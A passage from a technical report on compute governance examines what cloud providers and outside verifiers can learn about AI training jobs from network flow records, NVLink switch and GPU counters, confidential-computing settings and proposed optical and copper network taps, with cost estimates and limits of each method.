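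When each rack holds a complete replica, pipeline traffic stays inside the rack and only gradient traffic crosses between racks, so distinguishing pipeline from data parallelism is less useful. The provider could still count eight replicas but couldn't tell how the tenant had split each one. Eight pipeline stages with tensor-parallel groups of eight would look much the same as a single stage split across 64 GPUs.

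Gradients can also stay on NVLink while only pipeline transfers cross the network. In one benchmark in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, DeepSeek-V3 ran on 256 GB200 GPUs with four pipeline stages and expert-parallel groups of 64. If the software placed each stage in its own rack, the network would carry no gradient burst at the end of a step. The provider could instead look for the pause while the pipeline empties and refills, which occurs once per step in the usual schedules. It could infer four stages from the chain of racks but would have no direct evidence of the number of replicas.

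Timelines would lose detail inside the rack. On eight-GPU servers, pipeline transfers give the provider many readings per step from each server. If a whole replica fits in one rack, the provider gets only one burst per step from all 64 GPUs. A single slow GPU would delay the entire rack's burst, so the provider could identify the rack but probably not the GPU. Liu and colleagues already have this problem on a smaller scale, since most of SkeletonHunter's false detections came from faults inside servers, including connections between GPUs. This loss matters much less to someone who only wants to know how many GPUs trained a model and for how long.

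A larger domain doesn't necessarily conceal the size of the model either. For the 8-billion-parameter model, rearranging the formula for visible gradient traffic gives the size of the gradients with 72 domains and with eight:

2,272 GB ÷ (2 × 71) = 16 GB, and 224 GB ÷ (2 × 7) = 16 GB

At two bytes per gradient, both amounts correspond to 8 billion parameters, so the provider gets the same answer despite missing 90% of the bytes. This requires the provider to know the number of bytes per gradient and which domains hold copies of the same parameters, and the software to use an efficient hierarchical all-reduce. A wrong assumption about any of these could change the result by a factor of two or more.

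### Jobs that fit in one rack

All of these inferences require some traffic between racks. LLMPrism would not list a job that runs within one rack, because there would be no flows to group, and changing the merging rule would not help.

How many jobs this affects depends on the platform. The 19 jobs that LLMPrism found averaged roughly two NVL72 racks in size, so some may well have fit in one. Liu and colleagues report that jobs on Alibaba's platform tend to use a few standard numbers of GPUs, such as 128, 512 and 1,024, all too large for a single rack.

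For smaller jobs, the provider would still have rental records and storage traffic, but it could not tell from either how long a training step took or how the tenant had split the model.

### Training, inference and uncooperative tenants

Jiang and colleagues knew that the jobs LLMPrism analysed were training jobs, and they did not test whether it could distinguish training from inference. A regulator would need to make that distinction before counting a job's computation as training. The two can look alike on the network. *RAPID-LLM* (2025), a paper on modelling cluster performance, notes that inference largely reuses the communication patterns of training's forward pass.

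Training traffic differs from inference traffic mainly because of the backward pass. Training sends gradients back through the pipeline and usually exchanges them between replicas, while inference does neither. A large job with replicas in several racks should therefore be fairly easy to classify. If all the gradient exchange stays inside racks, as it could in the DeepSeek-V3 benchmark, the provider would have to rely on seeing pipeline transfers in both directions. If the whole job stays inside one rack, the provider would not see those transfers either.

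*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes that regulators could classify workloads with data from individual chips or from other devices such as network switches, but it reports no test of the switch data. The closest experimental result, in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo, 2026), used the power draw of a single GPU rather than network data to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

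Neither provider tested its system against a tenant who wanted to mislead it. LLMPrism and SkeletonHunter help keep jobs running quickly, so tenants normally benefit when the systems work well. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that even innocent behaviour can confuse their method, for example when a user starts a group of containers only to debug a model or uses a new form of parallelism. They suggest letting users switch off the probing in such cases or add hooks to their own software to confirm the inferred layout. Both remedies depend on the tenant's cooperation, which a provider checking compliance with a compute threshold couldn't take for granted.

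## Manufacturers' documentation on what NVLink reports to the provider

LLMPrism and SkeletonHunter both depend on the scale-out network, so they miss traffic that stays inside an NVL72 rack. However, each NVIDIA GPU counts the bytes that cross its own NVLink links, and each NVLink switch counts the bytes that pass through its ports. A provider that can read those counts may recover some of the missing information.

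NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) is the usual tool for reading a GPU's counters. It reports utilisation, temperature, power, errors and NVLink throughput. In its 2026 guide to choosing monitoring tools, NVIDIA recommends DCGM for GPUs and for NVLink connections inside a server, but lists a different product, NMX, as required for rack-scale NVLink. NMX manages the NVLink switches and collects measurements from them.

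A provider could install both and still keep no record of NVLink traffic. NVIDIA advises operators to watch a short list of measurements and remove any they don't use. Its suggested list for an InfiniBand cluster without rack-scale NVLink includes the amount of data sent through each InfiniBand port. For each GPU, it includes utilisation, memory activity, power and errors, but not NVLink throughput. That is sensible for finding faults, which is the guide's purpose, but a provider that stored only these measurements would know how much data had crossed the scale-out network and not how much had crossed NVLink.

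### Port counters on the switches

The nine switch trays in an NVL72 rack run their own operating system, NVOS. NVIDIA's *NVLink Interface Commands*, part of the NVOS manual, describes a command that shows how many bytes and packets have entered and left one NVLink port. The command also counts dropped packets, errors and multicast packets, which a switch copies to several GPUs at once. Monitoring software can request the same figures over the network.

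In the manual's example, 108 KB has entered the port in 384 packets, and the same amount has left it. The output doesn't include the packets' contents or, unlike a flow record, their sources and destinations.

A provider can tell which GPU each port's counts belong to, because each of the rack's 1,296 switch ports connects to only one GPU. Each GPU connects to 18 ports, and adding up their counts shows how much the GPU has sent to the rest of the rack and how much it has received. The counts include every transfer between GPUs, because all of them go through the switches.

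Another counter in the manual, which gives the number of bits the port has physically received, would be badly misleading as a measure of traffic. In the manual's example, the count is about 778 trillion, and the time since the counter was last cleared is listed as 1,945,856 minutes, or 3.7 years. The "minutes" label is almost certainly wrong, because if the unit is milliseconds, the time is about 32 minutes and the average rate is exactly 400 gigabits per second, the full speed of the link. The link therefore seems to transmit at full speed all the time, even when it has almost no data to carry, as fast links commonly do to stay synchronised. A provider that relied on this counter would record a fully loaded link when the GPUs were idle.

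The manual also describes a command that clears the byte counters, but only "for the user running the command". One user apparently can't erase the totals that another user sees, which would be useful to a provider that shares switch access with a tenant.

### Collecting the counts for a whole rack

NVIDIA supplies a program called NMX-Telemetry to gather the measurements, because reading 1,296 ports one at a time would be slow. The program runs on the rack's leader switch, alongside the program that controls the NVLink network, according to NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management*. The data cover ports, adapters, cables and switches, according to NVIDIA's *Collected Data*.

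Version 0.8.0 of NMX-Telemetry added a rack identifier and port counters from individual GPUs, CPUs and switches, according to NVIDIA's *Changes and New Feature History* (2025). Because NMX-Telemetry runs on a switch, an administrator may be able to use it to read the GPU's end of a link without installing anything on the tenant's machine.

Other monitoring software can fetch measurements for the whole NVLink domain from a single network address. NVIDIA's *NMX Telemetry (NMX-T) Documentation* marks this interface as public, unlike those that only programs on the switch can use. The provider's administrators can use certificates to restrict who has access.

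NVIDIA's *Prometheus Metrics Endpoint* warns that the interface returns only the latest sample, so a provider has to fetch and store the readings regularly. If the provider misses a reading, the next total still includes those bytes, but some information about when the traffic occurred is lost. For a job with six-second training steps, one reading per second would probably show the rhythm of the steps.

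The rack-wide feed probably includes byte counts by default, but this is a little less certain. NVIDIA's documentation gives only identifiers and errors as example counters and refers customers to a separate document for the full list, but it does use received bytes and transmission rates to illustrate formatting and filtering. Every switch has the byte counts, since the NVOS command displays them, so at worst a provider would have to request them from each of the nine switch trays.

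Base Command Manager, NVIDIA's software for administering clusters, collects only some of what NMX provides. *High-Speed Fabric Management* lists ten NMX metrics, all of them counts of equipment, such as the number of GPUs or healthy switches. In its example, the software reports 492 GPUs and 15,552 ports in seven racks, but no data on traffic. A provider that relied on these ten metrics would know that NVLink was working, but not how much it was being used.

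### What the byte counts can establish

Byte counts would give the provider some of the missing information about a job that fits in one rack. For example, training the 8-billion-parameter model with a full replica on each of 72 GPUs sends no gradients over the scale-out network. With a ring all-reduce, the GPUs send one another 2 × 71 × 16 GB, or 2,272 GB, over NVLink at every step. That is about 32 GB per GPU and 1.75 GB per port, and it takes at least 35 milliseconds at NVLink's full speed. With frequent enough readings, the provider could see the total rise once per step and measure how long each step takes.

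The provider couldn't work out the model's size from this total alone. Nine replicas of a 71-billion-parameter model, each on eight GPUs, would also exchange 2 × 8 × 142 GB, or 2,272 GB, of gradients per step. The larger model would probably have tensor-parallel traffic too, but the counters add all bytes together regardless of purpose.

NVLink switches can complicate this further by summing the gradients from several GPUs and returning the result, so each GPU sends its gradients only about once instead of almost twice. A provider that assumed a ring all-reduce would then underestimate the model's size by nearly half. NMX-Telemetry has what NVIDIA calls reduction counters, which presumably record these operations. High readings would suggest an all-reduce rather than the exchange of tokens between experts, because a switch can't add up tokens that are going to different experts.

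Per-GPU totals also don't show which GPUs are exchanging data. A rack of 72 GPUs has 72 × 71 = 5,112 possible sender-receiver pairs, but the counters give only 144 totals, one for data sent and one for data received by each GPU. A single job on all 72 GPUs could produce the same totals as nine unrelated jobs on eight GPUs each. Comparing the timing of bursts on different ports, as SkeletonHunter does with network cards, might distinguish the two cases.

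Partitions may give the provider an easier way to separate some jobs. An administrator can divide an NVL72 rack into partitions, which are groups of GPUs that the hardware isolates from each other. GPUs in different partitions can't exchange data over NVLink, so a partition's size limits how many GPUs in the rack can work together over NVLink. But by default all 72 GPUs share one partition, which NVIDIA recommends in most cases unless some workloads have strong security requirements.

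For jobs that span several racks, a map of the NVLink domains is more useful than the byte counts. LLMPrism's merging rule would need such a map to recognise a single job on NVL72 racks. The *Network Transport and Fabric Visibility* part of NVIDIA's requirements for AI clouds specifies that an interface return the unique identifier of each machine's NVLink domain. NVIDIA also asks for the identity of the scale-out switches that connect each machine to the rest of the network. It says this is to help schedulers place jobs efficiently, and it labels both items "INFO", which may mean that it doesn't test for compliance. But a provider that can give its tenants these identifiers can also use them in its own monitoring.

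### An early system for reading NVLink counters

Cloud engineers used NVLink counters well before rack-scale domains became available. *Moneo* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitoring system that Microsoft had deployed in its Azure cloud to measure how tenants' jobs used the hardware without changing the tenants' code or tracing its execution. In the paper's tests, tracing with NVIDIA's Nsight lengthened the training steps of an image-recognition model by more than 50%.

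Moneo instead reads hardware counters through the chip makers' management tools and the operating system. It supports both NVIDIA GPUs and AMD GPUs, which have their own fast link, xGMI. To limit the load on the system, Moneo takes readings less often when peak values are stable and more often when they change. In tests on 30 machines, training throughput with Moneo was between 1.28% lower and 1.8% higher than without it, which looks like ordinary variation.

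The team published NVLink and InfiniBand rates for three kinds of training on servers with eight A100 GPUs. The NVLink rates are for one GPU, while the InfiniBand rates are for all the network cards in a server, so the last column shows the NVLink rate multiplied by eight. The comparison assumes that both rates cover the same period.

| Job | NVLink per GPU | InfiniBand per server | Share of bytes leaving the server |
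|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, data parallelism | Up to 40 GB/s | About the same | About 11% |
| GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, tensor and pipeline parallelism, 192 GPUs | About 30 GB/s | Under 2 GB/s | Under 1% |
| GPT-3 mixture of experts, 128 GPUs | About 35 GB/s | Over 100 GB/s | Over 26% |

The GPT-3 result agrees with Li and colleagues' later measurement that less than 1% of the bytes could have left the server. The layout is consistent with a single replica, with tensor parallelism inside each of the 24 servers and pipeline parallelism between them, so there may have been no gradients to send. The other two rows show that the figure can be much higher for other kinds of training.

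These three jobs are easy to distinguish if both rates are known. The ratio of NVLink to InfiniBand traffic was about 1 for data parallelism, more than 15 for tensor and pipeline parallelism, and less than 0.4 for the mixture of experts. But Jiang, Xiong and colleagues already knew what each job was and didn't test whether the rates could identify an unknown one. One example of each kind also isn't enough to tell how much the ranges overlap. On an NVL72 rack, the expert exchange might stay on NVLink, which would remove the most obvious difference in the table.

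The NVLink rate also varies a lot between models that use the same method. In data-parallel training on a single server, the highest rate was 33.1 GB/s for GPT-2, 19.4 for VGG11, 13.8 for BERT-Large and 3.9 for ResNet50. Even the GPT-2 rate was about 11% of NVLink's capacity, so a low reading doesn't mean the GPUs were idle.

Other Moneo measurements are more useful than its NVLink rates for estimating a job's total compute. GPU utilisation records only whether a GPU was running anything at all, so an estimate based on it could be several times too high. In the mixture-of-experts job, it averaged about 90%, while only about 20% of the GPU's processing units were active on average. Moneo also records how much of the time the matrix units are working, which is a closer measure of the amount of arithmetic. In single-server training, this peaked between 21% and 35%, compared with up to 90% for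 a test program that did little besides use those units. A provider with this reading for every GPU in a rack could make a fair estimate of a job's compute without any network records.

### Who can read the counters

Moneo reads the counters through small programs running on the machines that contain the GPUs. A provider can easily install these programs if it manages those machines and tenants only submit jobs or containers. Installing them is harder if tenants rent virtual machines or whole servers.

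A provider usually gives a virtual machine direct control of a GPU (pass-through). *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that only the driver inside the virtual machine then has access to that GPU. DCGM works through the driver, so the tenant can read the GPU's counters, but the provider can't unless the tenant agrees to run the provider's software. The same is largely true of bare-metal rental, where the tenant controls the machine's operating system.

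The provider can normally also get data through the server's baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer with its own network connection that technicians use for repairs and updates. The BMC can give access to data such as a GPU's temperature and performance counters, whatever the main operating system is doing. Nertney and Mandakolathur don't specify whether these counters include NVLink throughput.

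| Arrangement | GPU counters through the driver | GPU counters through the BMC |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs or containers on a machine the provider manages | Provider | Provider |
| Virtual machine with pass-through | Tenant | Provider |
| Bare-metal rental | Tenant | Provider, if it keeps control of the BMC |
| Confidential virtual machine | Performance counters off in normal use | Health information only |

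The switch counters in an NVL72 rack are outside this arrangement because the switch trays are separate machines with their own operating system. NVIDIA makes the cluster administrator responsible for managing them. If several tenants share a rack, the administrator almost has to be the provider, since anyone who controls the switches can change the partitions that separate the tenants. A customer that rents whole racks could reasonably ask to run the switches itself, and the provider would then have to insist on keeping access to the counters.

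The larger domain therefore has one advantage for monitoring. In an eight-GPU server, the switch chips are part of a machine the tenant may control. In a rack, they are in separate trays, and their administrator can read them without going through the tenant's operating system. The provider no longer sees the traffic on its scale-out network but may be able to count it without the tenant's cooperation.

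### Confidential computing from Hopper to Vera Rubin

Confidential computing could take much of this access away. What it does to NVLink depends on the generation of GPU.

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with its Hopper generation in 2023. It later added a mode for servers with eight Hopper GPUs that encrypts data between the CPU and the GPUs but leaves NVLink traffic between GPUs unencrypted. When it announced the mode's general release, NVIDIA said it had removed NVLink encryption to improve performance. The mode puts all eight GPUs and the server's four switch chips under the protection of one confidential virtual machine. The tenant's machine would probably control the switches, so the provider could find it hard to read their counters even though the NVLink traffic is unencrypted.

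The next generation, Blackwell, does encrypt NVLink in eight-GPU servers. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists two of them, the HGX B200 and HGX B300, for confidential work on several GPUs. NVIDIA requires every GPU in the server to be in confidential mode and belong to the same virtual machine. A provider would therefore know that all eight GPUs were serving one tenant, even if it could learn nothing about the job.

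Neither the GB200 nor the GB300 NVL72 is on that list. One likely reason is that the method Nertney and Mandakolathur describe relies on security features in Intel or AMD processors, whereas these racks use NVIDIA's Grace processors. The method also protects at most eight GPUs at a time, far fewer than a rack contains.

That may soon change. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promotes a newer option, Confidential Bare Metal, as a way for developers of frontier models to use infrastructure around the world. Super Protocol (2026), a company that sells confidential computing software, expects to support GB200 and GB300 racks through this option, and its list dated 21 October 2026 still has both under "Expected". This is a supplier's forecast rather than a confirmation from NVIDIA, so existing Grace Blackwell racks may not yet be able to run in a confidential mode.

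NVIDIA is much clearer about its next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72. *Confidential AI Solutions* describes rack-scale confidential computing across NVLink, with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one security domain. NVIDIA presented this feature at the CES trade show in January 2026, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). It could let a tenant protect a job on all 72 GPUs, compared with only eight on a Blackwell server.

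### Whether encryption hides the byte counts

Encrypting data doesn't by itself hide how much of it there is. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe AES-GCM, the method NVIDIA's GPUs use, which produces an encrypted message as long as the original and adds a short tag for detecting changes. A switch can count encrypted packets as easily as unencrypted ones. In the earlier example, the traffic would be slightly more than 2,272 GB per step and would follow the same pattern over time.

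However, Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA disables the GPU's performance counters in the full confidential mode, because an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. The BMC normally gives technicians detailed access to the GPU, but in confidential mode it gives them only anonymous information about the card's health. The provider would lose Moneo's most useful readings, including the activity of the matrix units.

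This is a design choice by NVIDIA. Its GPUs have a development mode that keeps encryption on but lets developers read the performance counters, which they need to make their software faster. The hardware can therefore encrypt and count at the same time. A regulator that wanted some counts to remain available under confidential computing would be asking for a change of policy, although the change would weaken a protection tenants have paid for.

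It is unclear whether NVIDIA applies the same policy to the port counters on NVLink switches. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper covers only the counters on GPUs, and it dates from August 2025, before NVIDIA announced confidential computing for a whole rack.

Operators need port counters to find links with errors or dropped packets, and the provider normally has to replace the faulty part. NVIDIA could leave the error counters readable and hide the byte counts, much as it reduces the BMC's access to health information. But NVIDIA would have to separate measurements that NVOS now displays together.

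The argument for hiding the byte counts is that they can reveal the same kind of information as the GPU's performance counters. Frequent readings could show how long a training step takes and when a job started or stopped. If NVIDIA considers the GPU's performance counters a risk, it would be a little inconsistent to ignore the byte counts on the links next to the GPU.

The switches can add up gradients, but they can't usefully add numbers that they receive in ordinary encrypted form. If the Vera Rubin rack still uses the switches for this in confidential mode, they would have to decrypt the data and would therefore need to be inside the protected domain. NVIDIA would then have a stronger reason to limit what an administrator can do on them. If the switches only forward encrypted packets, the provider can manage them as it does now without gaining access to any content.

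A provider that lost every NVLink and GPU counter could still record how many racks the tenant had rented and for how long, what crossed the scale-out network, and how much electricity the racks drew. Power meters outside the GPUs don't depend on NVIDIA's software. Gargiulo's test on a single GPU suggests that power readings can help distinguish training from inference, though they would be a poor substitute for a count of arithmetic operations.

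### The cost of confidential mode

The effect on providers also depends on how many tenants turn on confidential mode, a choice in which performance is an obvious consideration. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports tests of a 397-billion-parameter language model on an HGX B300 server. Confidential mode lowered throughput by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests. The loss was largest with short prompts and 128 simultaneous requests.

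These are the manufacturer's own results, and they cover inference only. The model is too big for a single B300 GPU at one byte per parameter, so the test must have included some encrypted NVLink traffic. NVIDIA attributes the performance loss mainly to the extra time it takes to send work to the GPU securely and to slower transfers between CPU and GPU. Training tends to give the GPU larger pieces of work, which would reduce the first delay. But tensor-parallel training can put far more traffic on NVLink, and NVIDIA's earlier decision to leave NVLink unencrypted on Hopper suggests that encrypting this traffic can slow it significantly. The performance loss for a large training run could be lower or higher than the published range.

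A company that considers its model weights its most valuable asset might easily accept a loss of a few percent, especially if it has to train in someone else's data center. VentureBeat cites research by IDC, a market-research company, and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, which found that 75% of organisations were adopting confidential computing. That figure includes many organisations that want to protect customer data rather than train large models, so it is weak evidence of how many training runs will use the feature.

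## An engineering study of tapping AI data-center networks

A provider can usually trust its own measurements, but a government checking whether a rival state is keeping an AI agreement can't simply accept the rival's figures. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note by Cankaya updated in April 2026, examines whether network taps could give that government reliable evidence. Anjay Friedman and Mauricio Baker contributed to the note.

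In this scheme, the data center's operator declares how it uses its computing power, and an outside verifier checks the declaration. The verifier suspects the operator may leave something out, and the operator worries that the verifier's equipment could be used to steal its models or data. A provider's own monitoring, such as LLMPrism, normally involves no such distrust.

### How a tap would produce evidence

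A tap copies the content of a transfer, which a flow record does not include. In Cankaya's scheme, the tap calculates a hash of the content, a short code that would almost certainly be different if even one bit changed. It sends the verifier only the hash and the time, and the operator keeps the original data. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes, and the operator delivers the matching data to a secure computing cluster. The cluster confirms that the data match the hashes and re-runs part of the declared job to see whether it generates the same data, all without the verifier seeing the model.

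However, a hash matches only an exact copy, and repeating a calculation on GPUs can give slightly different numbers. The operator also couldn't store all the gradients from a large run until the verifier asked for some of them. Cankaya therefore suggests that taps on the links between accelerators could take random samples of the data and keep the samples themselves.

The verifier would need to check only a small sample of the operator's records. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculated that if 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.999^3,200 ≈ 0.96). The number of checks needed does not depend on the total amount of traffic, but the calculation applies only to traffic that crosses a tap.

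### Which traffic a tap captures

Data-center networks have several levels. GPUs form racks, racks form larger groups, and the groups form the data center, which has its own links to the outside world. Taps on all the links at one level capture the traffic at that level and any traffic on its way to higher levels, but they miss traffic that stays at lower levels.

Taps would capture very different amounts of Llama 3 405B's training traffic depending on their level in the network. If the job ran on NVL72 racks with 64 GPUs in each, about 309 TB of gradients and parameters would leave the racks at every step. Cankaya's main example is a group of 256 GPUs, which would hold two of the job's 128 replicas and add up their gradients before sending them on. Taps between the 64 groups would therefore capture only 63 × 2,430 GB, or about 153 TB, per step. Taps at the edge of the data center would capture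 none of this traffic.

The same rule applies to a provider's switches. Replacing flow records with taps would let an observer see the content of each transfer, but no more of the traffic inside the rack.

Traffic between the data center and the outside world passes through every level, so taps at the edge capture all of it if the building has no other connection. Cankaya argues that capturing and screening traffic perfectly at the edge would in principle make all other taps unnecessary, because the operator has to send instructions in and get results out.

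### What the taps would cost

Cankaya's estimates are shares of the cost of the whole data center.

| Links | What the taps capture | Coverage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility edge | Instructions, users' requests, results | All traffic | Under 0.01% |
| Storage | Training data, model weights, checkpoints | Hashes of all traffic | About 0.3–0.5% |
| Optical links between accelerators | Gradients, activations | Random samples | About 0.2–1.5% |
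| Copper NVLink | Mostly tensor-parallel and expert traffic | Random samples | No estimate |

Edge taps are cheap because very little traffic leaves the building. Cankaya estimates that a group of 256 H100 GPUs serving DeepSeek's models would produce 385,000 tokens per second. Each token leaves in a message of about 250 bytes, most of it formatting, so the group would send a total of 0.77 gigabits per second (Gb/s). That is about 3 megabits per second for each GPU, less than a hundred-thousandth of what its network card can carry.

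A data center with 200,000 GPUs would send out about 600 Gb/s. Cankaya allows for 100 times as much, and tapping that much would take about 150 FPGAs (chips with circuits that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture) and 300 optical transceivers. This hardware would cost $885,000, compared with about $9.3 billion for xAI's Colossus 1 data center.

Storage traffic is heavier but comes in bursts. DeepSeek's published figures show a peak of about 40 GB/s and an average of about 3 GB/s, so several groups of GPUs could share the same tap hardware. For a 256-GPU group worth $12 million, the parts Cankaya lists cost $35,000 to $60,000 in total, or the 0.3–0.5% of the group's value shown in the table. An appendix to the note gives 0.6–0.75%. This higher estimate fits the listed prices if it includes about $37,000 for new transceivers, which some clusters would need before anyone could tap their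 storage links.

The links between accelerators carry too much data to record in full. A 256-GPU group in Cankaya's example can exchange 204.8 terabits per second (Tb/s) with other groups. His design puts a splitter on every fiber and uses an optical switch to connect one randomly chosen fiber at a time to an FPGA. The FPGA records 0.01% of the traffic, or about 20 Gb/s, and the operator can't predict which transfers it will record. The parts cost about $25,000, or 0.2% of the price of the group. For Llama 3 405B, 0.01% of the traffic between groups would still be about 15 GB per step.

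The top of the range, 1.5%, is for taps at lower levels of the network, where many clusters use optical equipment that doesn't suit splitters. Replacing that equipment later would add about 1% to the data center's total cost, while ordering suitable equipment with the cluster would add only about 0.1%.

All these figures are for parts. They leave out installation, any downtime, and the secure cluster that re-runs the operator's work.

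### Splitting light and copying electrical signals

Light in a fiber is fairly easy to copy. A passive splitter, made by fusing fibers together, diverts 5% or 10% of the light to the observer and lets the rest continue. It needs no power and adds no delay.

Splitting off light for an observer weakens the original signal. A 10% split reduces it by about 0.5 decibels (dB), out of an allowance of roughly 3 dB that also has to cover losses in the fiber and its connectors. Cankaya cites data from Meta's data centers in which some links already receive much weaker light than others, and he expects that even a 0.5 dB loss would noticeably increase failures across a large cluster. He therefore prefers a 5% split, although it gives the observer a fainter copy. The cheaper multimode fiber common on short links has even less margin, and no suitable amplifier exists for its wavelength.

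Copper has no equivalent of the passive splitter at these speeds. NVLink in an NVL72 rack uses electrical lanes that run at up to 224 Gb/s and carry two bits at a time as one of four voltage levels. The signal can lose up to 45 dB, which leaves about one thirty-thousandth of its original power. The receiver has to digitise the signal and correct the distortion (equalisation) before it can tell the four levels apart. A tap would have to do the same and then send a fresh copy to the receiver.

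The rack also has many of these lanes, 5,184 in total, which is consistent with the figure of about 5,000 copper cables. Each of its 1,296 NVLink connections uses two 224 Gb/s lanes in each direction, which together carry 400 Gb/s after error correction. An observer could capture every transfer by tapping only the 2,592 lanes from the GPUs to the switches.

The amount of data is less of an obstacle. At full speed, the rack's NVLink traffic is about 1,037 Tb/s, counting both directions, so a 0.01% sample would be 104 Gb/s. Cankaya estimates that processing 400 Gb/s would take less than a quarter of a mid-range FPGA. One such chip could therefore handle the samples from a whole rack if it had access to the signals.

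### Two possible taps for NVLink

One option is to modify the NVSwitch chip. The data inside it are already digital, so extra circuits could copy random samples to a separate monitoring port. Cankaya expects these circuits to take up very little of the chip, about as much as the circuits manufacturers already include for testing, and to add no delay to normal traffic. But only NVIDIA can change the chip's design, and racks already in use would need new switch chips.

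This option also requires the verifier to trust NVIDIA's chip to copy the right data. With fiber, the verifier can receive the light directly, and the operator can put its own splitter on the tap's output to confirm that only hashes are leaving. Cankaya lists the trustworthiness of copper taps as an open question.

The other option is a retimer, a chip that receives a weakened signal, cleans it up and sends it on. To do this, it must hold a clean digital copy of the data. Cankaya expected the first models for 224 Gb/s lanes, such as Credo's Blue Heron, to enter production in the third quarter of 2026. Standard retimers don't expose their internal data, so a manufacturer would have to add an output for it. The verifier would need the cooperation of a retimer company, and probably of NVIDIA too, since the rack's cable cartridges are passive and may have no space or power for thousands of extra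 circuits.

Current retimers add about 60 nanoseconds each time a signal passes through one, and faster models will probably add more. Cankaya calls this delay significant, but it would hardly affect a large training run. Suppose Llama 3 405B kept its tensor-parallel groups of eight, and every transfer passed through two retimers. Each GPU takes part in about 512 tensor-parallel all-reduces per step, and a ring all-reduce among eight GPUs has 14 transfers in sequence:

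512 × 14 × 120 nanoseconds ≈ 0.9 milliseconds

A step takes about six seconds, so the loss would be well under 0.1%, as long as the delay didn't also reduce the links' throughput. Inference sends much smaller messages and would be more sensitive to the delay. For training, getting a manufacturer to build the device looks like a much bigger problem than its speed. Cankaya expects either option to be costly and complex, and to need at least a year of development before manufacturing could begin.

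In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion. They considered NVLink very difficult to tap because its links are proprietary and carry terabytes per second. Taps between servers would capture less but be easier to build, since those links are about a tenth as fast and have more open specifications. Baker also contributed to Cankaya's note, so the two assessments aren't independent.

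### Optical links in larger domains

Copper works at these speeds only over three to five metres, so larger domains may need optical links. An observer might be able to tap those links with optical splitters.

NVIDIA's planned 576-GPU domain, for example, joins eight racks. A row of eight racks is about five metres long, so at least some of the NVLink connections between them will probably be optical. (Cankaya groups NVL576 with the copper domains, perhaps because the name used to refer to a single rack.) Splitters on the optical links would capture traffic between racks but miss traffic within each 72-GPU rack, which an observer of an NVL72 also misses today.

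Even this would require reading a fainter signal. Many current links send 56 billion symbols per second. At that rate, a 10% split delivers between 0.3 dB less and 2.7 dB more light than a good receiver needs. Newer links send 112 billion symbols per second. With the same transmitters, the light would be 2.2 to 5.2 dB too weak for the best receiver Cankaya found, so he thinks taps on these links will probably need amplification. The data format could also be a problem. A tap can use Ethernet's public standards to tell where a message begins, but a verifier might need NVIDIA's help to interpret NVLink traffic.

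Optical links can be almost as hard to tap as copper, as in Google's TPU pods. Links inside each 64-chip cube are copper, while those between cubes are optical and send light in both directions through the same fiber. The components that separate the two directions, called circulators, weaken the signal, and the pod's optical switches weaken it further, leaving little light for a splitter to divert. Ordinary transceivers, which use a separate fiber for each direction, would be easier to tap but would double the number of optical-switch ports Google needs.

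Cankaya warns that an entire frontier training run could finish inside one pod without its traffic crossing a tap on the scale-out network. An Ironwood pod has a calculated capacity of more than 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, which supports this warning.

### Relying on storage and the edge

As domains grow, Cankaya expects taps on storage links and at the facility edge to become more important. Even a job that stays on NVLink normally saves checkpoints. The secure cluster could start from one checkpoint, train on the declared data and check whether the result approximately matches the next. This tests the computation itself without needing a record of the NVLink traffic. Baker and colleagues suggest that taps between servers might be more useful as a supplement to such re-runs than as proof on their own.

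Re-running checkpoints tests only the work that an operator has declared. To find undeclared work, the verifier also has to account for all the GPUs' time. Baker and colleagues propose comparing readings from power meters and other sensors with what the declared jobs should need. Cankaya and colleagues designed their edge taps to make it hard to get the results of undeclared work out of the building, but they acknowledge that the taps wouldn't directly stop the work.

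The edge design also assumes that inspectors watch the building closely enough to rule out any other connection. Two governments might agree to that in a treaty, but it would be an unusual condition for a commercial cloud.

No one has yet built the complete system. Cankaya and colleagues give a detailed design for the edge device, but their software simulation handled about 39 Mb/s. A typical link at a data center's edge carries 100 Gb/s, more than 2,000 times as much. They expect a hardware demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months. The German stock exchange already uses similar FPGA-based devices to record and time-stamp trading traffic.

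The edge estimate is the most convincing of the three because it could be much too low and edge taps would still meet Cankaya's cost target. He aims for a cost below 5% of the monitored computing hardware, and ideally below 1%. Edge taps could cost 100 times his estimate and still come to around 1% of the data center. By contrast, if the upper estimate for accelerator links were four times too low, their cost would be 6%.

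Analysing the captured data may be harder than collecting it. According to Baker and colleagues, no one yet knows how to prove, from the data that accelerators exchange, that a cluster ran only the declared code.

### What governance proposals expected providers to know

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that cloud providers act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. Providers would identify large training runs and estimate how much computation they used. The paper, which draws partly on interviews with six providers, lists network bandwidth both between and within accelerator servers among the data that some providers already collected.

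On NVIDIA systems, most bandwidth within a server is NVLink bandwidth, so the proposal assumed that providers had at least some visibility into NVLink use. Microsoft's Moneo shows that this was realistic for machines the provider manages. Heim and colleagues noted that providers have difficulty measuring accelerator utilisation on bare-metal machines. They did not give the same warning about bandwidth within a server, although both measurements normally depend on the tenant's driver.

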